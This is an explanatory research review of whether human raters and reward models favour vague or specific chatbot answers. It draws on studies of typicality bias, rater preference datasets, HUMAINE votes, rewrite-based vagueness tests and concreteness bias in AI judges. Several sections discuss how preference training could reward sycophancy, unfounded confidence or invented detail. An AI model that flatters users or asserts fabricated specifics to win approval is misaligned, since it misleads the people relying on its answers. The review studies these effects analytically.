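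A bias towards typical wording could favour general statements, because a stock phrase such as "a balanced diet is important" is probably easier for a base model to predict than a particular food and quantity. This is an inference, as Zhang and colleagues didn't measure vagueness. Typical wording can also be exact, as in "Water boils at 100 °C at sea level".

Typicality bias makes optimisation favour the answers that were individually most likely at the start. If answers are equally good in other respects, the ideal trained model raises each one's starting probability to the power γ = 1 + α/τ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a chatbot starts with one stock general answer that it gives 5% of the time and 95 specific answers that it gives 1% of the time each. With α = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, γ is 6, so the general answer goes from five times as likely as any specific one to 5⁶,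 or 15,625, times as likely. Its share rises from 5% to over 99%, even though the chatbot initially gave a specific answer 95% of the time.

The HelpSteer estimates can't be used directly in this formula because they apply to the average probability per token (a word or part of a word), while γ applies to the probability of the whole answer. The example also works only if the specific answers vary so much that none of them is the most common answer. If one were, typicality bias would favour it instead.

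*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that a reward model that predicts raters perfectly will reproduce their liking for conventional answers. Collecting more preference data therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

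## Do people who rate AI answers prefer vague ones?

People who compare chatbot answers mostly don't prefer vague ones. They tend to choose answers that address the question and give them something to use, and to reject answers that deflect. They also favor warmth, optimism and confidence, though usually less strongly. In some data, people do prefer vague encouragement to practical advice, most clearly on Reddit, where they vote on advice that someone else asked for. All this evidence is about people's choices, not the reward models trained on them.

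### Finding out what raters reward

Researchers can pick a feature such as politeness and check whether raters prefer polite answers, but they will miss any features they don't think to check. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a method that discovers the features first, and applied it to seven preference datasets.

They start with an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. For each pair of answers, A and B, they subtract B's list from A's. The result captures how the answers differ, but a person can't read it. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that summarises this difference and then rebuilds it from the summary. The summary has 32 slots, but a typical pair uses only about four. With so few available, the network does best if each slot tracks a contrast that recurs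 across many pairs, such as lists in one answer and paragraphs in the other. A positive value in a slot means A has more of that feature, and a negative value means B does.

A language model then reads five pairs with large values in a slot and describes what separates the answers. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the second model's labels match the slot's values well enough. Finally, they estimate how the feature relates to winning:

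P(A wins) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Including ℓ makes β a comparison between answers of equal length. This matters because longer answers often win and have more room for detail.

Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate, meaning how often answer A wins when it has more of the feature minus how often it wins when answer B has more. They shuffle the order of the answers, so a change of 17 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 58.5% of the time and loses about 41.5%.

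The features seem to capture something that raters notice. In one dataset, some raters explained their choices in writing. The method never used these explanations, but 60% of them matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

These effects are still correlations. Answers with a given feature may win more often because raters like that feature or because it tends to accompany something else they like. Movva and colleagues note that a reward model can learn the feature in either case. Their figures are therefore better evidence of what training might pick up than of why raters chose as they did.

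### Practical answers usually win

Five of the datasets have features that bear on vagueness:

- In Community Alignment, raters chose among four answers from a single model, which had instructions to express diverse values.
- HH-RLHF contains conversations that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant.
- On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors talk to two anonymous chatbots and vote for one.
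- In PRISM, crowdworkers talked to 21 models, often about their values or a controversial topic.
- The Reddit data pair two comments on the same post and count the one with far more upvotes as the winner.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Gives concrete suggestions without turning to social or philosophical critique | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises actionable steps over abstract mindset advice | +17 |
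| Community Alignment | Offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −25 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly and specifically | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Includes specific, actionable details | +6 |
| Community Alignment | Takes a broad approach without singling anything out | +3 |
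| PRISM | Offers generic emotional support instead of actionable advice | +7 |
| Reddit | Leaves out measurements, exact data and links | +7 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of actionable guidance | +10 |

Raters preferred specific answers in the first six rows and vaguer ones in the last four. The largest effects are all in the first six rows, but some of them probably overstate how much raters prefer specific answers.

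In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. When a beginner asked for help building a website, for example, the losing answer opened with the environmental impact of having one. The raters were not hostile to the cause, since three quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The 36-point gain for concrete suggestions may partly reflect the same dislike of digressions, because that feature also describes answers that avoid them. The 17-point gain for actionable steps is more convincing evidence of a preference for concrete advice, since advice about mindset is at least an attempt to help with the problem.

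The same doubt applies to optimism. Optimistic answers gained 12 points in Community Alignment, but the feature being measured also includes leaving out social and systemic critique. Raters may have enjoyed the optimism or disliked criticism they hadn't asked for. An optimistic answer can also be full of practical detail, so this result is weak evidence about whether raters prefer vagueness.

Controlling for length could hide some of the reward for being specific. If an answer wins because it has three extra sentences of useful instructions, the regression may attribute the win to its length.

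### Where encouragement beats advice

The Reddit results come closest to showing a preference for pleasant vagueness. Comments that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance gained 10 points in win rate, while concrete, actionable advice made no difference. But Reddit users didn't reward empty comments in general. Concise, direct advice gained 31 points, a definitive answer gained 8, and a brief reply with no substance lost 12.

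Reddit is also the dataset least like the usual training data for chatbots. People rather than chatbots wrote the comments, and most of the voters probably hadn't asked the question. Someone with a leaking tap needs to know which part to replace, but other voters may prefer a funny story about a flooded kitchen. This may explain why Reddit users favoured comments without measurements or exact data, although Movva and colleagues didn't test it.

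PRISM is harder to dismiss because its raters had written the prompts themselves. Generic emotional support gained 7 points, and concrete suggestions made almost no difference (−1). However, the study encouraged people to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, and a question about whether God exists doesn't call for concrete suggestions. The raters clearly wanted an answer of some kind, since an informative reply of several sentences gained 44 points over a refusal or a brief acknowledgement.

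Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Only 12 of the 25 Reddit features and 13 of the 23 PRISM features had a statistically significant relationship with winning, compared with 29 of 31 in Community Alignment.

### Confidence and hedging

Raters often reject answers that sound unsure, but the data tend to combine expressing uncertainty with deflecting the question. The HH-RLHF feature that lost 14 points covers both. An answer that gives a 30% chance of rain expresses uncertainty without deflecting, and the 14-point figure doesn't show how raters would judge such an answer.

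Other results suggest that raters mainly dislike responses that fail to answer. In Community Alignment, answers that said the right choice depended on the user's preferences and circumstances did about as well as definitive recommendations (+1). PRISM raters penalised responses by 10 points for expressing uncertainty instead of answering, but they also penalised definitive opinions by 8 points.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied hedging in PRISM more directly, using 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people on a scale from 1 to 100. They counted phrases expressing caution or caveats and compared answers to the same prompt, allowing for other features such as length. Answers with more of these phrases scored about the same as answers with fewer. Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI lowered ratings by about two points for each standard deviation increase.

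On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, confidence seems to help. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, took 10,000 conversations from the site and had an AI model decide which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. They combined the results into a measure called strength:

strength = relevance × (2w − 1)

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the answers differ on the trait, and w is how often raters prefer the answer with more of it in those pairs. If the answers differ in confidence in half the pairs, and raters prefer the more confident one in 60% of those pairs, the strength is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10.

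Confident statements also had a strength of 0.10, as did giving more examples, while an avoidant tone scored −0.07 and admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. These figures don't control for length, which had a strength of 0.16, so examples may have scored well partly because they make answers longer. Still, a preference for confidence and examples would do little to make a chatbot vague, though it could lead to confident, detailed answers that are wrong.

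### Substance and flattery in HUMAINE

The largest recent source of evidence is HUMAINE, an ongoing study by Prolific, which sells access to human raters. Participants talk to two anonymous models about something that matters to them and choose a winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models, cast by participants in the UK and the US up to June 2026.

Prolific found that the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering 2.49 times as often as a less effective answer won with the help of length or flattery. The 95% confidence interval was 2.39 to 2.60.

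That ratio appears to leave out most of the votes. In mid-2025, the gap between the two kinds of victory was about 10 percentage points, and surface appeal decided 6.6% of contests. If those contests are the victories won on length or flattery, the two kinds together made up only about 23% of votes. The gap has since narrowed to about 6 points, while the share decided on surface appeal has risen towards 9%, which would put the recent ratio nearer 1.7. Prolific attributes the change to competing models becoming more alike in substance, so that flattery decides more contests.

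A second analysis estimated how each feature affects an answer's odds of winning, adjusting for the overall strength of the model that wrote it. The last column of the table converts each odds ratio into the chance that an answer wins if it scores one standard deviation higher on that feature than an otherwise evenly matched answer.

| Feature | Odds ratio | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 1.31 | 57% |
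| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.28 | 56% |
| Fit to the user's situation | 1.21 | 55% |
| Sycophancy | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.96 | 49% |
| Calibration | 0.91 | 48% |

Calibration means that an answer's confidence matches how likely it is to be right. Prolific takes the last row as a sign that raters prefer unfounded certainty to appropriate hedging. It also found that reasoning models score very well on helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness but finish in the bottom half for preference, which fits the strong result for engagement. Prolific says these models come across as careful and clinical. Raters therefore want more than substance, even if substance matters more to them than flattery.

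Without the adjustment for model strength, the odds ratio for sycophancy rises from 1.12 to 1.33. This increase suggests that models that win more often are also more sycophantic. Prolific attributes the difference to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but that would associate sycophancy with losing and make the unadjusted figure lower than the adjusted one. A reward model's only inputs are the prompt and the answer, so it would learn from the larger, unadjusted association.

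Even the smaller effect could matter after training. In the ideal case with τ = 0.1, training raises an odds ratio to the tenth power, so 1.12 becomes about 3 and 1.28 becomes about 12. Sycophancy and substance are almost uncorrelated in these data (0.04), so a chatbot can add praise to a useful answer without making it less useful. Adding vagueness usually does make an answer less useful, because the answer then commits to little. Training on these votes would therefore encourage some approval-seeking but not much vagueness.

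HUMAINE reports no result for vagueness itself. The closest feature it covers is how well an answer fits the user's situation. Prolific suggests that when two answers are close, raters may favour the one that commits to a recommendation, but its own test doesn't support this. It had an AI model propose features that might explain the raters' choices, including naming sources and committing to a recommendation. Prolific then scored answers on these features without knowing the winner, and using the scores made its predictions 1.4 percentage points worse. Its best predictors pick the winner only about 66% of the time, so much of what decides these votes remains unexplained.

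The content scores also come from AI judges, whose preferences may affect what counts as substance. Prolific doesn't release the conversations, so outsiders can't check the scores. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that human judgement is worth paying for. The broad result is still plausible because Movva and colleagues found a similar preference for useful answers in data from other sources.

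### What raters cannot check

None of these studies can show whether raters reward accurate detail or any detail at all. Suppose a dataset pairs specific answers with vague ones, and 80% of the specific answers are accurate. One group of raters checks every claim and chooses the specific answer only when it is accurate, which is 80% of the time. Another group can't check anything but likes detail, and also chooses the specific answer 80% of the time, regardless of accuracy.

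| | Raters who check | Raters who can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Specific answer wins when accurate | 100% | 80% |
| Specific answer wins when inaccurate | 0% | 80% |
| Specific answer wins overall | 80% | 80% |

A researcher who knows only which answers are specific sees only the bottom row and can't tell the groups apart. A reward model trained on the first group's choices might learn to recognise accuracy, but one trained on the second group's would learn to reward invented figures as highly as real ones.

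To separate the groups, someone has to establish which claims are true without relying on the raters. Movva and colleagues instead removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Their results therefore describe what people like in advice and opinion, where there is often no single right answer.

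Findeis and colleagues included accuracy as a trait, and raters tended to prefer the answer that the study's AI model labelled more factually correct, with a strength of 0.11. This is weak evidence that raters notice accuracy, because the model's accuracy labels are unreliable. Two of the researchers checked them by labelling 101 pairs of answers themselves. When the researchers and the model both found a difference in accuracy, they agreed on the more accurate answer only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model also tended to label the same answers as more accurate, longer, better structured and more confident, and Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that its biases may have exaggerated these links. If the model and the raters both favoured confident detail, raters would appear to care about accuracy even if they didn't.

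HUMAINE has a similar problem. An AI judge reading a conversation can assess whether an answer appears to meet the user's goal, but an answer with a false dosage or an invented court case may also appear to meet it. The low calibration score is uncertain too, because judging whether confidence is justified requires knowing whether the claim is right.

After each PRISM conversation, participants rated how factual and informative their chosen answer was. Chen and colleagues found that these ratings rose with the answer's length relative to the alternatives (a standardised association of 0.09) but hardly at all with its density of numbers and capitalised names (0.01). Participants don't seem to have treated figures and names as a sign of accuracy in themselves. But nobody had independently checked whether the answers were correct, so the study can't show whether participants would have noticed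 false figures.

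## Do reward models prefer vague answers more than people do?

In the most direct test so far, reward models chose the vaguer of two answers about 61% of the time, while people seem to have chosen it no more than about 20% of the time. Most of the gap comes from the people's strong dislike of vague answers, since 61% is not far above the 50% expected by chance. However, the people were the researchers who ran the study, and the vague answers also differed from the specific ones in other ways. It is also unclear whether the reward models learned this preference from human approval.

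### Rewriting an answer twice

Bharadwaj and colleagues presented the test at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They studied five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. To isolate each feature, they made their own pairs of answers with a procedure called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). For vagueness, it works like this:

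1. GPT-4o answers a question as helpfully as it can.
2. GPT-4o rewrites that answer to make it vaguer.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the vague version to make it more precise and concrete.

The comparison is between the answers from steps 2 and 3, both of which GPT-4o has rewritten. Rewriting can change an answer's tone or smooth its phrasing, and a reward model might respond to those changes instead of the vagueness. If the vague version were compared with the original, only the vague version would have these side effects. Because both answers are rewritten, the side effects should roughly cancel out. They may not cancel exactly, because the specific answer was rewritten twice and the vague one only once.

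To test for vagueness, the researchers used 100 questions about natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They took 78 from KIWI, a dataset of research questions written by people, and generated 22 more on similar subjects. They reasoned that scientific questions call for exact and detailed answers, so a preference for vague answers would be a clear fault.

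They then calculated a skew rate, which is how often a model prefers the vague version, and a miscalibration rate, which is how often it disagrees with the human majority. Suppose that people choose the vague answer in two pairs out of ten and a reward model chooses it in six. The skew rate is 20% for people and 60% for the model. If the model's six pairs include the people's two, it disagrees with them on four pairs, so its miscalibration rate is 40%. If the six include neither of those two, it disagrees on eight, and the rate is 80%.

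Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, two from Google's Gemma family of language models (2 and 27 billion parameters) and two from Meta's Llama family (3 and 8 billion). They also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as AI judges.

### Close to indifferent

The table shows how often the reward models and people chose the version with the exaggerated feature.

| Exaggerated feature | Reward models | People |
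|---|---|---|
| Length | 60% | 34% |
| List structure | 90% | About the same |
| Jargon | 48% | 21% |
| Sycophancy | Below the human rate | About 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Roughly 12–20% (estimate) |

The study shows how often people chose the vague answer only as a bar in a chart, but the rate can be estimated from its other figures. The gap between reward models and people averaged 20.5 points over the five features, or 102.5 points in total. The gap was 26.4 points for length, 26.6 for jargon and zero for structure, which leaves 49.5 for vagueness and sycophancy together. If the sycophancy gap was between zero and eight points, the vagueness gap was between 41.5 and 49.5, and people chose the vague answer in about 12–20% of pairs.

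Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs. This is mostly a result of their choosing vague answers more often than people do, rather than a separate failure. With a skew rate of 61% and a human rate of 12–20%, a reward model must disagree with people on at least 41% of pairs, even if it ranks the pairs perfectly. If its choices were unrelated to people's, the two would disagree on about 57%.

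With only 100 pairs, the margin of error on 61% is about 10 points either way, so the reward models may have had almost no preference. They failed to penalise a fault that people penalised heavily, which is a different problem from strongly rewarding it.

The skew rate also counts only which answer scored higher, but training a chatbot depends on the size of the lead. Suppose a reward model prefers the vague answer by 0.2 points in 61 pairs and the specific answer by 2 points in the other 39. Its skew rate is 61%, but specific answers score 0.66 points higher on average. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer, ideal training with τ = 1 would cut the share of vague answers from 50% to 38%. With a much weaker penalty (τ = 0.1), the share would rise to 54%, because small leads would count for almost as much as large ones. The skew rate would still be 61% if the vague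 answers led by 2 points and the specific answers by 0.2.

The AI judges chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, far more often than people did, while the reward models chose it less often than people did. A result for reward models therefore may not hold for AI judges.

### An overview that could describe any field

Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "How has clarification question generation been studied in the NLP community?" The question is about research on getting computers to ask users what they mean.

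The specific answer is in prose. It describes a shift to transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, and names BERT and GPT as examples. It also explains that researchers can train such models on ambiguous dialogues.

The vague answer is a bulleted list with eight headings, including "Data Utilization", "Ongoing Challenges" and "Prospective Trajectories". It mentions "an array of datasets" and a "spectrum of methodologies" without naming any. Like Forer's personality sketch, it is so general that readers learn little about the subject from it. Most of it would still be true if the question were about machine translation.

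The reward model chose the vague answer over the specific one, which the human majority chose. The specific answer isn't very specific, though, which makes the contrast less stark. The published extract names no study or dataset, and it credits the new models with "a remarkable ability" to understand context. About the only claim a reader could check is that the field moved to transformers.

A preference for lists could also account for much of the 61%, if many of the vague answers were lists and the answers they were compared with were prose. In the separate test of structure, reward models chose the more structured answer in about 90% of pairs. People liked lists just as much in that test, but the people who judged vagueness were specialists, who may have been less influenced by formatting.

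### Breadth and vagueness

The rewriting instructions create a similar problem. To make an answer vaguer, GPT-4o had to write an overview that "sounds comprehensive" by briefly covering a wider range of topics. To make it specific again, GPT-4o had to expand on the one topic most relevant to the question while keeping the length roughly the same. The final pair therefore consists of a shallow answer about many topics and a deeper answer about one.

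A reward model might choose the first answer for its breadth. Someone who asks how a community has studied a subject arguably wants an overview, and an answer that covers only one approach would be incomplete. A test of vagueness alone would need two answers that cover the same material, such as "Exercise affects blood pressure in important ways" and "Regular exercise lowers blood pressure." A reward model that prefers broad overviews might still choose the second sentence.

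The experiment provides only limited evidence about glittering generalities, because its vague answers were dull surveys of a research field, with none of the emotional appeal of words like "freedom" or "progress". Their closest political equivalent is a manifesto that mentions every issue without taking a position on any.

### Who judged the answers

Crowdworkers judged the pairs for the other four features, but three of the study's authors judged the vagueness pairs because the questions required knowledge of NLP. They followed the same instructions as the crowdworkers and decided each pair by majority vote. However, they knew what the study was about and the vague versions are easy to recognise, so their expectations could have influenced their choices.

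The authors' agreement rate on vagueness was 85.7%, the highest for any feature. The measure gives a pair 1 point if all three raters agree and two thirds of a point if one dissents. After two pairs without a clear majority were dropped, the rate works out to 56 unanimous decisions and 42 split ones. Random votes would score 75%, so the vagueness labels are more consistent than chance, but the labels for length (71.9%) and sycophancy (74.1%) are not. However, the authors could have agreed this often just because they all disliked vagueness, even if they knew nothing about which answers were more accurate.

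Few of the people whose choices a reward model learns to predict are likely to be NLP researchers, and non-specialists might find a broad overview more useful than a paragraph about BERT. If so, the reward models could have predicted ordinary raters' choices correctly while disagreeing with the experts. Movva and colleagues' finding that people usually prefer practical answers makes this less likely, but their data concern advice and opinion more than technical questions. Having ordinary raters judge the same 100 pairs would help settle this.

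### Four models, one training set

All four reward models learned from the Skywork collection of about 80,000 preference pairs, so their results are closer to four versions of one experiment than to four independent ones. If something in the Skywork data favours vagueness, all four models could have picked it up.

One possible cause is OffsetBias, a synthetic dataset in the collection. It is meant partly to counter concreteness bias, the tendency to reward numbers, citations and technical detail whether or not they are true. A reward model trained on such data might learn to penalize detail in general. The preference for vague answers would then be a side effect of trying to correct the opposite bias, and reward models trained without OffsetBias might not share it. The experiment included no such model.

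### Is human approval the cause?

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims go unpenalized because they are hard to prove false. They didn't test this, but they did look for signs of each preference in the training labels.

The study recorded which answers in 2,500 Skywork pairs showed each feature, using GPT-4o's yes-or-no judgements for vagueness. When only one answer was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The study reports no comparable preference for vague answers.

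The correlations support the same conclusion. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a positive one here means that people tended to choose the answer with more of the feature. In the training data, the correlation was positive for structure and jargon. For vagueness, it was about the same as in the rewritten pairs, where the human judges mostly rejected the vague answer. So the training labels probably leaned against vagueness, or at least didn't favour it.

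Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that standard training turns slight patterns in the data into much stronger preferences. This conclusion fits the case of structure well. A reward model that learned the raters' 65.5% preference exactly would score structured answers slightly higher, so it would choose the structured answer in every pair that differed in nothing else. The skew rate doesn't measure how large the difference in score is, so a rate of 90% doesn't require the model to be wrong about what raters like.

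The explanation doesn't work as well for length or vagueness. Length had a correlation of −0.09 with human choices but 0.67 with a reward model's choices. Exaggerating a slight dislike of long answers should produce a stronger dislike, not a preference for them. Likewise, if raters disliked vague answers in the training data, exaggerating that dislike should make a reward model penalize vagueness more.

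Human approval could still be an indirect cause. Raters may have rewarded lists and broad coverage, and the reward models may have favoured vague answers that had those features. But the OffsetBias pairs in Skywork don't record spontaneous human choices, so not everything the models learned from Skywork reflects approval. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the preference for vague answers by retraining the models on pairs that label the vague answer as worse, but this doesn't show where the preference came from.

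### The greatest thing ever

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment more relevant to the vocabulary of propaganda. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, they used ten reward models to score one-token replies to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tried every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code.

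Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four models. The smallest Gemma-based one gave its highest score to "LOVE", and its top twenty included "wonder", "HOPE", "JOY" and "bliss". Another of the four, a Llama-based model from the same developer, ranked "freedom" first, followed by "LOVE" and "LIFE", with "Opportunity", "UNITY" and "loyalty" not far below. Several of these are broad, positive words of the kind used in political campaigns.

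These scores are weak evidence about longer answers. The reply had to be a single word naming something supremely good, and "love" is a sensible choice. No one-word reply could offer a detailed, checkable alternative, so a high score for "freedom" doesn't show that a reward model would score a paragraph praising freedom above one explaining a law. Reward models also learn mainly from full answers, and their scores for isolated tokens may not predict how they score full answers.

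The models' scores also depended on the question. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, words with negative meanings scored highest. A reward model that favoured pleasant language regardless of the question would have kept giving high scores to "love" and "joy".

A few words, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", scored well for both the best and the worst thing. "Depends" is the nearest thing in the study to a vague answer, but it may be a reasonable reply when a question has no correct answer, so its high scores aren't necessarily a fault. "Sonder" isn't noncommittal, since it means the realisation that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own.

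Christian and colleagues also found that the models tended to score common words higher than rare ones. All ten models did this for the best-thing question. After controlling for how positive or negative each word was, the researchers found the pattern in only two models for "best", but in five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". This resembles the typicality bias that Zhang, Yu and colleagues found in human ratings, though neither study measured vagueness.

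The reward models' rankings were all positively correlated but still differed considerably. Of the two models from the same developer, the Gemma-based one gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based one gave them mostly to fragments of code. An average across several reward models, such as the 61% for vagueness, may therefore hide large differences between them.

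### Preferences from before the preference data

Some of a reward model's preferences might come from pretraining, when the language model inside it learns from a huge amount of text before seeing any preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* with 54 versions of the one-word question, half asking for something good and half for something bad.

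They compared how the same ten reward models ranked 263 words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The differences were moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations.

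They also appeared among the highest-scoring replies, which matter most when developers train a chatbot. On average, the Gemma-based models' top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models' top ten included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The researchers found the same split in the language models that the reward models were built on. Even before any training on instructions or preferences, Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words as replies to the positive questions, and Gemma gave relatively more to communion words.

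They then used the formula for ideal training in reverse. Since such training multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/τ), one can treat any model π₂ as a trained version of another model, π₁, and work out the reward that would have produced it:

r(y) = τ · log(π₂(y)/π₁(y)) + a constant

With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, this gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. A word that both models almost never produce can still have a huge ratio, so the researchers multiplied the logarithm by the word's average probability under the two models. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 10% and Llama gives it 40%. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.39 and the average probability is 25%, so the weighted score is 0.35. If a word fragment has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama, the logarithm is 6.9,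 but the weighted score is practically zero.

When the researchers applied this to small versions of the two models, "Freedom" scored highest out of more than 85,000 tokens. "Love" came second from the bottom, above only a formatting mark. They repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every one. The gap generally grew with model size.

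Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings, using the Skywork collection for one set of models and a separate dataset for another. The difference between agency and communion appeared again and was hard to remove with more preference data. Reward models trained on the same human choices can therefore end up with different values.

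A preference for vague answers might also come from pretraining, which would explain how reward models could have it when the training labels don't. But the finding that Gemma favours "love" and Llama favours "freedom" is about two abstract virtue words, so it doesn't show that either model favours such words over specific claims.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' 100 pairs could provide a better test. Researchers could check whether pretrained models already assign more probability to the vague answers, then train reward models from those same models with and without OffsetBias. If the preference appeared only with OffsetBias, the training data would be the cause. If the pretrained models already had the preference and it remained after both kinds of training, pretraining would be the likelier source.

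## When do raters and reward models prefer unsupported detail instead?

Raters and reward models tend to prefer unsupported detail when an answer looks expert and is hard to check. People overlook more factual errors in confident answers, and older or smaller AI judges often choose a worse answer once it contains figures or technical terms. Reward models make the same mistake, though less often than the weakest judges. The newest AI judges mark answers down for invented citations, even when those answers are better.

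### Confidence hides errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* shows how tone affects the errors people notice. The researchers had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, instructing them to write either authoritatively, as if they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as if they didn't. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions marked whether each answer contained factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

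The crowdworkers reported too few errors whatever the tone. The error rate they reported was 5.3 percentage points below the researchers' rate for cautious answers, 16.2 points below for answers written without any instruction about tone, and 22.3 points below for assertive answers.

Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex language had no comparable effect on how many errors crowdworkers reported.

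The researchers knew what they were studying and may have missed errors themselves. An answer can also be assertive without being detailed, as in "Exercise will transform your life." But an assertive tone should help specific answers most, because a vague answer contains few errors to overlook. In the earlier error-checking calculation, the specific answer does better as the rater becomes less likely to catch an error.

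### Fourteen pairs of answers

*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) identified concreteness bias, the tendency to reward impressive detail whether or not it is true. The team ran AI judges on existing tests, looked for patterns in their mistakes and tried each suspected pattern on more examples.

The researchers used these examples to make a test of 80 pairs of answers covering six biases. They kept a pair only if they all agreed which answer was objectively right, and neither answer could be more than twice as long as the other. In the 14 pairs that test for concreteness bias, the wrong answer has the impressive details. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so it gave 28 verdicts on concreteness.

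GPT-4o chose the right answer 26 times and GPT-3.5 chose it 17 times. PandaLM, a model trained specifically to judge answers, chose it only 4 times, which is much worse than guessing. Reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the answers makes no difference. Two of the four reward models ranked all 14 pairs correctly, and the other two ranked 10 and 8 correctly.

This test is too small to rank the models, and some of its examples came from cases that judges had already got wrong. It shows that detail can mislead a judge, but not how often that happens in normal use. It also doesn't suggest that preference data creates the bias, since a small Llama model gave 15 correct verdicts before training on a large collection of preference data and 26 afterwards.

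Park and colleagues also built the OffsetBias training data, which may be one reason reward models chose vague answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test. In each of its 8,504 pairs, the worse answer is attractive but seriously flawed. For 3,062 of these pairs, GPT-4 wrote the worse answer to a slightly different question, while the better answer came from a weaker model or an existing dataset. The worse answer is therefore off topic but, as Park and colleagues note, more concrete in style.

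These pairs could train a reward model to check relevance without penalizing detail, but Park and colleagues acknowledge that their data introduces a bias in the opposite direction. Their results show little sign of a bias against concrete detail, although the test could easily have missed one. A reward model that penalized detail should rank all 14 concreteness pairs correctly, but one that ranked all 14 correctly before training with OffsetBias ranked 13 correctly afterwards.

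### Adding detail to the worse answer

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both answers in pairs that people had already compared. To test the effect of concreteness, they had it remove specific details from the better answer and add some to the worse one, changing as little else as possible. In their example, the better answer says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the worse one says that 0.110 is greater than 0.90 by 0.20.

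A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the rewritten answers. The researchers kept a pair only if Gemini agreed with the original human choice, which left 362 of the 500 concreteness pairs. They ran similar tests with citations and with confident wording. The table shows how many of a model's correct verdicts became wrong after the rewriting.

| Model | Details | Citations | Confident wording |
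|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46% | 28% | 35% |
| Auto-J (trained as a judge) | 75% | 42% | 46% |
| Seven reward models, average | 19% | 8% | 18% |

When the worse answer gained details, the reward models lost between 8% and 38% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model. The two best were trained on larger, more carefully filtered sets of preference data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models such as Claude resist false detail because they know more. Training a model specifically to judge may teach it to rely on surface features.

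Some of these changes may have nothing to do with detail. Across nine kinds of rewriting, one of the two best reward models went from right to wrong 288 times and from wrong to right 243 times, so rewriting changed many of its verdicts without pushing them strongly in one direction. The results for strong AI judges, however, may overstate how well they perform. The researchers discarded every pair in which added detail misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the remaining pairs are probably easier for models of similar ability.

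This test treats the answer people preferred as the better one, but that isn't always the more accurate one. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using 620 pairs of one objectively correct answer and one subtly wrong answer. The questions cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A language model rewrote only the wrong answer to make it more appealing in a particular way.

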